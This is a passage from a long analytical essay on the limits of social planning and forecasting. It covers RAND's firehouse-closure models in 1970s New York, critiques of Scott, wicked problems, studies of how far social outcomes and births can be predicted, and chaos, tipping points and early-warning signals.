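Here *D* is the average distance to a fire from the nearest free company, *A* is the area of the district, *N* is the number of companies in it, *b* is the average number out on calls, and *c* is a constant. Quadrupling the number of free companies halves the distance. Closing a company therefore adds least to the distance where companies are already close together, which in New York was in districts with many fires. The UFOA, the fire officers' union, says RAND's recommendations closed or moved companies in areas with the shortest response times and opened them in areas with the longest.

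The journalist Joe Flood, in *Why the Bronx burned* (2010), counts 13 closures and seven openings recommended in 1972, and says the closures included some of the busiest companies in the South Bronx. For the same changes, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that six of 375 companies were disbanded and seven relocated. The two counts agree if each relocation is treated as a closure and an opening. The city made further cuts during its budget crisis, and by 1978 it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

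For the later closures the city relied on a simpler "firehouse-siting model", which computed static response times, as though every company were waiting in its station. This assumption could greatly understate the effect of closures. Suppose a district has 16 companies and loses four. Under the square-root law, average distance rises by 15 per cent if all the companies are at home, but by 41 per cent if eight are usually out on other calls.

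Response time was also a proxy for the deaths and damage people cared about, as the analysts knew. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses such proxies and the difficulty of handling rare but important events such as deaths. But RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which related damage in 115,000 fires to the distance the first company travelled, came out five years after the first closures. Some popular criticism goes too far, such as the claim that RAND ignored traffic. Its analysts timed engines on real runs, over the objections of firefighters who threw stopwatches at the walls, and concluded that traffic and the hour of day made little difference.

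How much harm the closures did is still disputed. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, put much of the blame for the fires on RAND's recommendations. Their 1980 letter to the journal *Management Science*, *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, questioned the modellers' professional responsibility and competence. The modellers' *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* accused them of repeating old allegations on the pretext of criticising a paper that barely mentioned New York.

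The main rival explanation for the fires is insurance. From 1968, government-backed FAIR plans covered inner-city buildings that private insurers had refused, sometimes for more than the buildings were worth. The Philadelphia Fed's *Decay, Abandonment, and Profits* reports an estimate that cities in states that adopted the plans early had 32 per cent more building fires after 1968 than cities in states without them. Fires fell sharply after 1980, when reforms made the plans less generous. The historian Bench Ansfield argues in *Born in Flames* that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect the payouts (Temple University, 2025).

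Insurance is probably the better explanation for why fires started, but the firehouse closures that RAND's critics blame probably explain more about why some of them spread. The closures cannot have begun the crisis, because alarms had nearly doubled before the city closed any firehouse on RAND's advice. Comparing cities cannot show how many New York fires grew large because the nearest company was gone.

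RAND's advice had real effects, but politics limited its influence. RAND found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock although fires peaked in the evening, and the firefighters' union blocked every plan to change this. Its models had more influence when City Hall wanted cuts and needed a way to choose them. When the union and residents sued over the closures, the analysis helped the city win. *The Fires Next Time*, a New Politics review of Flood's book, faults him for saying so little about race in a story about who lost fire protection.

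The department did things differently when it faced new cuts in 2011. According to an account quoted in a forum thread, *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* (2017), it used three years of response times to calculate the effect of each closure, then sent the list of proposed closures to senior chiefs who had the authority to change it. The chiefs removed companies whose importance the data understated, such as those near a large hospital or natural gas tanks. This is roughly how Scott recommends using métis.

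### What Scott's critics get right

Scott chose schemes that had failed, so his cases can show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates. The economist Paul Seabright made a related complaint in a 1999 review. He described a couple who bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s, knew nothing about wine, and followed two professors' advice on the soil and the vines. A French guide compared their 1978 vintage to Château Lafite, though people who hear the story expect a disaster. Seabright thought that readers and writers share a bias towards stories in which textbook knowledge fails, and that Scott was unaware of it. He did find Scott compelling on a narrower point, that planners often failed because they were fixated on schemes that looked simple and orderly.

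Many public health successes depended on standard categories. London's death registers recorded causes and addresses, and in 1866 the statistician William Farr used them to trace a cholera epidemic in the East End to one company's water. The district was also the part of London that the new sewers did not yet serve. Smallpox vaccinators used a standard freeze-dried vaccine and forked needle, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. They also needed local knowledge. When William Foege's team in eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine in 1966, it asked missionaries with radios where the cases were and vaccinated around each outbreak, a method that later spread through the whole campaign.

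Scott accepted much of this. He credited the American disease-control agency's network of reporting hospitals with the discovery of several new diseases, and he wrote that an illegible society hinders a state that seeks public welfare as much as one that seeks plunder. Censuses serve both purposes. They provide the population figures needed to calculate death rates, and in 1941 officials used Amsterdam's population records to map where the city's Jews lived.

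More seriously, Scott offers little guidance on when to simplify. Farrell (2024), in *High Modernism made our world*, admires the critique but finds no comparable alternative in it, and notes that almost nobody, peasants included, wants to return to a society run on peasant knowledge. The successes suggest that the answer depends partly on how uniform the problem is and how quickly results show. Smallpox looks much the same in every village and a vaccinator can soon see whether the cases have stopped, whereas good farmland differs from one valley to the next and soil damage may go unnoticed for decades.

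### Classification by machine learning

Machine learning could make records much more detailed. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares its categories with those of the old bureaucracies, which sorted people into a few broad groups. Netflix sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them as their choices change. Such a system discards much less information than a census form and can pick up some knowledge that nobody has put into words. Farrell later wrote that language models are neither rules nor métis, and left open whether they will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

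Farrell and Fourcade worry more about whether people can correct the way they are classified. People who know how an office has classified them can object, as New Yorkers did when they lost their firehouses. Until the 1970s American lenders openly judged applicants by sex, marital status or neighbourhood. After Congress banned this, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and some newer scoring systems use signals as indirect as a phone's average battery level. Racial disparities can persist in the scores, but they are harder for applicants to see and organise against.

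The contrast is slightly oversimplified. The best-known maps of neighbourhoods that lenders avoided were drawn for a federal agency in the 1930s and circulated mainly among officials and lenders. American law now requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons. But those reasons help one applicant at a time and would not reveal a pattern across a district. A more detailed description helps a risk manager only if the people it describes can still point out its errors.

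### Wicked problems and the choice of goal

Even a complete description does not settle what the problem is. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that this is usually true in social policy. They called chess problems and equations "tame", because everyone can tell what the problem is and when somebody has solved it. A "wicked" problem has no agreed formulation and no stopping rule, so planners stop work on it when money or patience runs out. They also cannot test a solution without doing harm. If they build a motorway to see how it performs and then remove it, the people it displaced will not simply come back.

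Two more of their ten properties bear directly on the given-goals claim. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently. A wicked problem also has many possible explanations, and the choice among them determines the remedy. Rittel and Webber's own example was street crime, which people blamed on too few police, too many police, guns and lack of opportunity. New York's fires fit the same pattern:

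| Description of the problem | What an analyst would count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Engines arrive too late | Response times | Move or add companies |
| Engines are out on false alarms | Alarms by street box and hour | Send fewer engines to doubtful alarms |
| Some buildings are worth more burnt than standing | Insured value against market value | Limit the payouts |
| Landlords are abandoning housing | Empty flats and missing repairs | Repair the buildings or take them over |

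The client for this project was the fire department, which can act only on the first two. RAND had a separate contract with the city's housing agency. The division of work between offices had partly determined the remedy before anyone built a model.

Rittel and Webber were too pessimistic about explanations, though. Each row of the table contains a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine, as the comparison of cities with and without FAIR plans did for insurance. Research can reduce disagreement about causes even if people still disagree about values.

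Rittel and Webber also counted nearly all public policy questions as wicked, including the route of a motorway and the rate of a tax. The Dutch dikes would qualify too, since nobody can test a 1 in 10,000 standard by trial, yet the Dutch agreed on the goal and the work went ahead. A label that covers both the dikes and Tanzanian villagisation does not help a manager distinguish them. John Alford and Brian Head, in *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), treat wickedness as a matter of degree, which depends on how well people understand the problem and how far their interests conflict. This seems more useful, because a manager can then ask about each property separately. The city could reverse its trial of sending fewer engines to doubtful alarms within a day, but Tanzania could not undo the move of five million people that quickly.

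Conflict over goals can persist even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose two districts of equal size share 20 fire companies, and one has eight times as many fires as the other. Under the square-root law, the shortest average trip to a fire requires 16 companies in the busy district and four in the quiet one, while equal trips require ten in each. The 16–4 split makes the average trip 12 per cent shorter, but engines in the quiet district then travel twice as far as those in the busy one. More data would not show which split is right. "Improving balance" between districts, the aim the UFOA attributes to RAND, is closer to equal trips, and in a city with very uneven fires it moves companies away from the areas with the most fires.

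Green and Kolesar describe an allocation model from the New York work, published by Kenneth Rider in 1976, that made this choice explicit. A parameter let managers set the balance between the lowest average travel time for the city and equal travel times for its regions. Jersey City and Tacoma both used the model. The decision passed from the analysts to fire department managers, who were also unelected.

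## Inherent unpredictability: how much of social life can be forecast

A manager with complete records and an agreed goal still has to predict what will happen. Forecasts can fail because the data or the model is poor, which more work could in principle fix. They can also fail because the outcome depends partly on chance, which leaves irreducible error that no further data or better model would remove.

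Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, use a comet and a die to illustrate the difference between a mistaken forecast and an inherently unpredictable outcome. An astronomer who gets the date of a comet's return wrong has made a mistake. A gambler who knows that each face of a fair die has a one in six chance has the best possible forecast, but still can't say which face will come up.

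We cannot tell from a forecast's inaccuracy alone whether a better model would improve it. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, point out that if forecasts are already close to the limit of predictability, further work on the model wastes money, however inaccurate the forecasts are. If they fall far short of that limit, better forecasts may be worth paying for.

### Quality and luck

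Martin and colleagues treat the success of a film, a business or a tweet as a mixture of quality and luck. They measure the share that is due to luck as

$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\operatorname{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2$$

Here *S* is success and *Q* is quality, defined broadly to include anything stable about the item and its setting. Var(*S*) is the variance of success across all items. Var(*S* | *Q*) is the variance among items of the same quality, and 𝔼 averages it over all levels of quality. *F* is therefore the fraction of the variance that a forecaster could not predict even knowing every item's quality exactly. *R*², the fraction that the forecast accounts for, is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

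Suppose half of all songs are good and average 30,000 downloads, while the other half are bad and average 10,000. The standard deviation within each half is 10,000, so the variance within each half is 100 million. The total variance is 200 million, so *F* is 0.5 and nobody can forecast downloads with an *R*² above 0.5.

The equation holds only for that ideal forecaster. A real model also loses accuracy because its data and methods are imperfect, so one minus its *R*² is an upper limit on luck's share, which may be much smaller.

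Martin and colleagues looked for the limit of prediction on Twitter, where they had unusually rich data. They took 852 million tweets with web links from February 2015 and tried to predict how often people would retweet each one, fitting their models to the first three weeks and testing them on the last. They used only information available before each tweet appeared, which makes the task much harder than predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend. A studio deciding which film to make also has to forecast without early results.

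Information about a tweet's content explained almost none of the variation, with an *R*² below 0.05. Simple facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user had received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with complete information. That one measure did almost as well as all the others combined, so Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was chance. This is plausible, but all their measures may have missed the same thing, such as which of a user's followers were online at the time.

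They also simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew everything. Links spread like an infection, and a link's quality was its reproduction number, the average number of new people each person passed it to. They ran 8 billion simulated cascades, including 1,000 repeats from every starting point. When all links had the same quality, the highest possible *R*² was about 0.93 under conditions resembling Twitter. When quality averaged 0.2 and varied by 15 per cent, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each link's quality exactly. This is probably because more infectious links produce larger and more erratic cascades. Errors in estimating quality reduced the *R*² further.

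Martin and colleagues achieved an *R*² of 0.48 on real tweets, not far below the limit of 0.60 in their simulation, which suggests that better models would improve predictions only a little. But they acknowledge that the simulation was a drastic simplification, and *R*² is sensitive to a few enormous cascades.

### Running the same history eight times

We normally can't check whether a hit song would become a hit again if history were rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a way to do so in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

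Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts.

The researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds. The shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts, so the differences exceeded the ordinary variation between two samples of people. In a second experiment, the website listed songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more conspicuous. The worlds then differed even more, and the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost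 any other result was possible.

This is stronger evidence of irreducible error than the Twitter study provides. The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable participants, so knowing more about either would not have let a forecaster predict which songs would become most popular in a particular world. The experimenters thought that social influence would be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. But choosing a free song takes little thought, and people may copy each other less when they choose a job or a house.

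In 2019 the sociologist Michael Macy and colleagues ran a political version of the experiment, which *The marginal majority effect* reanalyses. American participants said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. In eight of the ten worlds they first learned which party's supporters had agreed more often so far, but not by how much. The same statement could become a Democratic cause in one world and a Republican cause in another. A health department may find it similarly hard to predict which party will oppose its next vaccination campaign.

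### Predicting individual lives

Governments already act on forecasts about individuals, for example when judges decide on bail or social workers decide which children are at risk. The largest test of such forecasts was the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). In it, 160 teams submitted predictions using data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents.

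The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also had six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family was evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether a parent was laid off or enrolled in job training.

The best *R*² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11 per cent compared with guessing the average for everybody, and 0.05 reduces it by less than 3 per cent. A simple model did nearly as well using only the mother's race, education and marital status and an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

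*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the scores support only the conclusion that forecasts made with the data typically available will probably be poor, not that lives are inherently unpredictable. Larger samples or better questions might still improve forecasts of some outcomes.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the survey had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died, after the age-nine survey. Her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades fell. Charles attended an online school, and in the one term that counted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted an average of 3.15 on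 a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was young.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected error of any such forecast into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

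*Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything the survey recorded about a child, and *f̂*(*X*) is the prediction. The first term measures how much outcomes vary among children with identical records. The second, the learning error, measures how far the prediction is from those children's true average outcome.

The first term, which they call irreducible error, is irreducible only for a fixed list of questions. Asking about helpful neighbours might have reduced it slightly. Bella's father was still alive at the time, so no question could have recorded his death, although health records might have shown a raised risk. Irreducible error in the stricter sense is what would remain if researchers had recorded everything they could have known in advance.

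Asking more questions reduces the first term but tends to increase the second, because the model has more to learn from the same number of families. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 numbers to estimate, but the Challenge supplied outcomes for only 2,121 families.

Prediction was also poor beyond those six outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average.

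Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The *R*² was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Each depends heavily on its value a few years earlier. Elaborate methods still added little. A model that used only a child's sex and height at age nine predicted height at 15 as well as the best of the thousands of models. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

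These results are preliminary and come from half of the families, and predictions over a few months would probably be more accurate than predictions over six years. An inaccurate forecast may still be more useful than the judgement it replaces. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that using a machine-learning model for bail decisions could reduce detention before trial by 40 per cent with no increase in crime.

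### How close are the models to the limit?

The American studies could not show how well a perfect forecaster would have done. Researchers can estimate this for births, because doctors have measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams also used government registers covering the whole population.

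Only 15 per cent of the people in the registers had a child in those years, so a forecaster who predicted no births would be right 85 per cent of the time without identifying anyone who had a child. The organisers therefore used the F1 score instead of accuracy. It combines precision, the share of predicted births that happened, and recall, the share of actual births that the model predicted.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

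F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If a model predicts only a few births, all correctly, but finds just a tenth of those that occur, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | about 5.9 million | 1,382 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
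| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.76 aren't directly comparable, because a high score is easier to get when a larger share of people have children. When the organisers reduced the share of births in the survey data to match the registers, the survey's score fell to 0.63. Predictions from the survey still scored at least as well as those from registers covering thousands of times as many people, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model based on that answer alone scored 0.64 on the original survey data.

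Sivak and colleagues note that the best register model scored three times as high as a simple demographic model, which got 0.19. The demographic model is a weak baseline, since predicting that everybody will have a child would score higher, at 0.26.

To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on age, partnership and intentions. Chance decided the rest, including how fertile each person was, when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. They then fitted a model that used all three factors, so any remaining error came from chance. If contraceptive failure causes 1 per cent of births, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it causes 17 per cent, the ceilings fall to 0.86 and 0.88.

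Chance in reproduction therefore limits how accurately births can be forecast, and current models are well below that limit. To reach it, the best survey model would have to raise its recall from 66 per cent to between 83 and 99 per cent without losing precision.

The true ceiling on prediction is probably lower than the simulated one, because the simulated people never changed their minds, lost a partner or put off having a child because they were made redundant. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between people as pure chance. Genetic or medical data might predict some of these differences, which would raise the ceiling.

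More data of the same kind would probably not close the gap. Adding register data on more than about 100,000 people brought only marginal gains. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. This suggests that the teams had used most of the information they could extract from the registers. It is much weaker evidence that the births they missed were unpredictable, because all the models lacked the same facts, including people's intentions.

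### Why totals can be easier to predict

A government planning maternity wards needs to know how many children people will have, but not which people will have them. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 15 per cent chance of some event in the coming year, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The best forecast of the share affected is 15 per cent, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0036$$

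or 0.36 percentage points. About 95 times in 100 the share will be between 14.3 and 15.7 per cent, although nobody can say whom the event will affect. One person's bad luck offsets another's good luck, which is why Knight's fire insurer can set sound premiums.

Studies of social prediction offer some evidence of this cancelling. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that had an *R*² of only 0.34 for individual tweets, but its predictions matched the average size of cascades with an *R*² of 0.98. Cantrell and colleagues found that scales combining several survey answers were easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median *R*² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. The improvement is small, partly because a scale combines a handful of answers about one family rather than data on thousands of separate people.

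Cancelling depends on independence. If every pair of people has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 0.36 to about 3.6 percentage points, and the manager has to prepare for anything from roughly 8 to 22 per cent. A correlation this small would be hard to notice in data about individuals, because learning that the event had happened to one person would raise the estimated chance for another only from 15 to 15.85 per cent. Adding more people barely reduces the uncertainty. For a million people, the standard deviation would be 0.036 points if they were independent, but with the correlation it would still be about 3.6.

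Correlations arise when something affects many people at once, such as a recession or a new law, or when people copy each other. In Music Lab, a song's share of the downloads combined many individual choices, yet it varied between worlds because participants could see what others had chosen. Chaos and tipping points, where a small disturbance can change a whole system, make totals even harder to predict.

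An error in the estimated average chance doesn't cancel out in a larger group. If the true chance is 18 per cent, a forecast of 15 per cent will be about three points too low however many people it covers. National birth forecasts carry this risk because nobody knows whether the habits behind recent birth rates will last.

Both problems can affect even insurers. New York's FAIR plans gave many landlords the same reason to want a fire at the same time, so the average chance of a fire rose and past losses became a poor guide to total losses.

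## Complex systems and computer models of whole societies

A system can be unpredictable even when it follows fixed rules, with no randomness, and the forecaster knows those rules. This is common in complex systems, because a small disturbance to one part can spread to the others and grow. The features that make prediction hardest are sensitivity to starting conditions, tipping points and fat-tailed losses.

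### Sensitivity to starting conditions

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout, which gave three decimal places instead of the six the machine had stored. Within a couple of simulated months, the results looked nothing like those of the first run. In a chaotic system like this one, the rules are exact, but almost identical starting points lead to very different futures.

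If a small error doubles every *d* days, its size after *t* days and the time *T* it takes to reach a size *E* that makes the forecast useless are

$$e(t) = e_0\,2^{t/d}, \qquad T = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

where *e*₀ is the error in the first measurement. Measuring ten times more accurately adds *d* log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every two days, that buys 6.6 days. An extra month would take a measurement more than 30,000 times better.

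Real doubling times are of this order. A 1998 analysis of temperature and pressure records, *Is Weather Chaotic?*, gave less than three days, and early models of the global atmosphere gave about five. But *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) reports that errors the size of a thunderstorm double within minutes. Better measurements capture smaller structures, whose errors grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches ten days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) cites published estimates of 7, 10 and about 14 days for the limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

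Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit on weather prediction. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions until GraphCast, an AI weather model, reproduced that weather as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. Real forecasters could not make these adjustments because they would not know the later weather. The same adjustments reduced a second model's error by only 21 per cent at best, so they must have partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

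Another reason for caution is that AI weather models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather, a widely used model, stays skilful for 9.3 days when it forecasts in 24-hour steps. A version with one-hour steps treats small errors more realistically but is skilful for only 2.0 days, probably partly because it has to reuse its own output 24 times as often. But similar experiments on a much simpler system gave the same result, so ignoring detail seems to improve forecasts of large-scale weather.

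Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the air, but nobody has equations of that quality for a society. Forecasters also measure the atmosphere several times a day, so errors have little time to grow.

### Tipping points and fat tails

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change in conditions moves a system into a very different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), use a standard model of a harvested population:

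$$\frac{dX}{dt} = X\left(1-\frac{X}{10}\right) - c\,\frac{X^2}{X^2+1}$$

Here *X* is the size of the stock, say of fish, and *c* is the maximum harvest rate. Solving the equation shows that the stock settles at 8.9 when *c* is 1 and declines gradually to 5.0 as *c* rises to 2.6. At 2.61 the upper equilibrium disappears and the stock collapses to about 0.4, which a forecaster extrapolating from the earlier decline would not have predicted. Returning *c* to 2.6 does not restore the stock, which recovers only when *c* falls below 1.79.

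A system near a tipping point can also be easy to move on purpose. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) describes research on "social tipping", in which climate campaigners or governments look for places where a modest push would set off a rapid switch to clean energy.

Fat tails affect the size of losses. In van Dantzig's dike model, the frequency of floods falls exponentially with their height, so enormous ones are vanishingly rare. With a fat tail, frequency falls much more slowly. A common form is the power law,

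$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the loss, *x*₀ the smallest loss that counts and *α* a constant. If *α* is 1.2, doubling the size of a loss divides its frequency by only 2.3, and the worst 1 per cent of events cause 46 per cent of all the damage. A manager with a record of 50 events has a 60 per cent chance of having seen none of those worst events, in which case the average past loss will look reassuringly low. If *α* is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average at all. Real losses have a ceiling, since nobody can lose more than everything, but it may be far above anything on record.

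Earthquakes have a tail of this kind. Earthquakes one magnitude higher are about ten times rarer, but each releases about 32 times as much energy, so a few of the largest account for most of the energy released.

### Early-warning signals

Tipping points would be less dangerous if a manager could see them coming. Scheffer and colleagues describe a possible warning, called critical slowing down, which doesn't require a model of the particular system. In the fish example, a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 0.78 per unit of time when *c* is 1, but at only 0.038 when *c* is 2.6, so recovery takes about twenty times as long. Suppose random shocks with standard deviation *σ* arrive at intervals of Δ*t* and the recovery rate is *λ*. Then

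$$a = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

where *a* is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before. With one shock per unit of time, *a* rises from 0.46 to 0.96 and the variance grows almost elevenfold. The warning signs are therefore slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance. Some systems also "flicker" between two states before settling in the new one.

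The results on social data are mixed. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found that autocorrelation did not rise before major crashes in three American and two European stock indices, but variance usually did. They concluded that markets crash because shocks grow strong enough to push them past a tipping point that is still some distance away.

A study of 115 years of data on the Dow Jones index found 16 periods of sharply rising variance. Nine preceded a crisis and seven were false alarms. The count of nine is generous, since it includes a 1983 crisis in Israel and the 1973 oil shock, which followed a war. The warnings came from a few months to five years before a crisis, so a regulator could not have known when to act.

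Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that earlier studies had failed to find warning signals because their data were too coarse. Using records of individual currency trades, they found reliable signals only when the interval between observations was shorter than the time the transition took. Governments publish most social statistics monthly or yearly, far less often than currency dealers, who generate data by the second.

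Archaeologists have tried the method on much slower changes. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo societies in the thirteenth-century American Southwest. Everyone left the Mesa Verde region, while the people of the Zuni region stayed and regrouped into large planned towns. Variation in settlement size increased before both changes. Variation in the size of public buildings, which the researchers used as a proxy for unstable institutions, increased only before the abandonment of Mesa Verde. Two cases are too few to establish this pattern.

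*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reports that most signals performed well in the majority of the case studies reviewed. However, researchers tend to pick records already known to end in a sudden change, and such records cannot show how often the signals give false alarms. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reports that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first and others slow down without shifting. Rising variance is therefore a reason for a social risk manager to look more closely, but poor grounds for a drastic intervention.

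### Does complexity defeat prediction?

The physicist Dirk Helbing, known for his models of traffic and crowds, has given many reasons for pessimism about modelling and steering whole societies. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) lists more than a dozen ways in which societies are harder to model than physical systems. For example, researchers have only one history to study, they take part in the system they observe, and the rules of social life change over time. *FuturICT* (Helbing, 2011) adds that even the most powerful computers could not optimise a strongly connected society in real time. He thought managers should stop trying to control the parts of a society and instead set rules under which people organise themselves well.

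Didier Sornette, who studies earthquakes and financial crashes, thinks scientists have drawn the wrong lesson from complexity (Sornette, 2008, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*). He accepts the mathematical proofs that for many complex systems the only way to learn the future is to let it happen. But those proofs are about predicting the future in every detail, and hardly anyone needs that much.

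His best example is a row of black and white cells that change colour according to their neighbours' colours. Under a simple rule called rule 110, the row can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut for working out its future. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld nevertheless found that they could group the cells and predict the coarse pattern with a much simpler rule. Chemists and engineers predict the pressure of a gas in the same way, without following its molecules. Hassanzadeh and colleagues later found, similarly, that weather models forecast better without the small scales.

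Sornette's claim about crises is more doubtful. He argues that the largest crashes are outliers with their own mechanisms, so researchers can sometimes detect them in advance. He also reports "pockets of predictability" in markets, when traders briefly move as a herd. The advance predictions he cites come from his own field, so they are not independent evidence. The false alarms that Guttal and colleagues counted also suggest such warnings have limited value.

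The disagreement is about whether a society has large-scale patterns that stay stable while the details change. It has some, such as death rates, but nobody has found comparably reliable patterns for wars and market crashes.

Despite his pessimism about control, Helbing proposed the most ambitious social model of the time. In 2010 he and Balietti expected global-scale simulation of societies to become possible within 10 to 15 years, and FuturICT was the plan to build such a simulation. A "Planetary Nervous System" would collect data from sensors and the internet, and a "Living Earth Simulator" would use the data to explore possible futures. Politicians and citizens could use this "Policy Wind Tunnel" to test a policy before adopting it. Helbing said he did not want to copy every person into a computer, because a model, like a map, should leave out whatever doesn't matter for the question.

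FuturICT competed for one of the European Commission's flagship grants, worth up to a billion euros over ten years, and reached the final six. In January 2013 the Commission chose graphene research and the Human Brain Project instead. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing the simulation of a whole human brain that its founder had promised.

Nobody can say what FuturICT would have achieved, but its main difficulty was that a simulated society can be compared with only one real history, as Helbing and Balietti acknowledge in their list. Engineers, by contrast, trust wind tunnels because they can compare the results with many aircraft in flight.

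### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

An earlier team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of the whole world, sponsored by the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues described the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold millions of copies.

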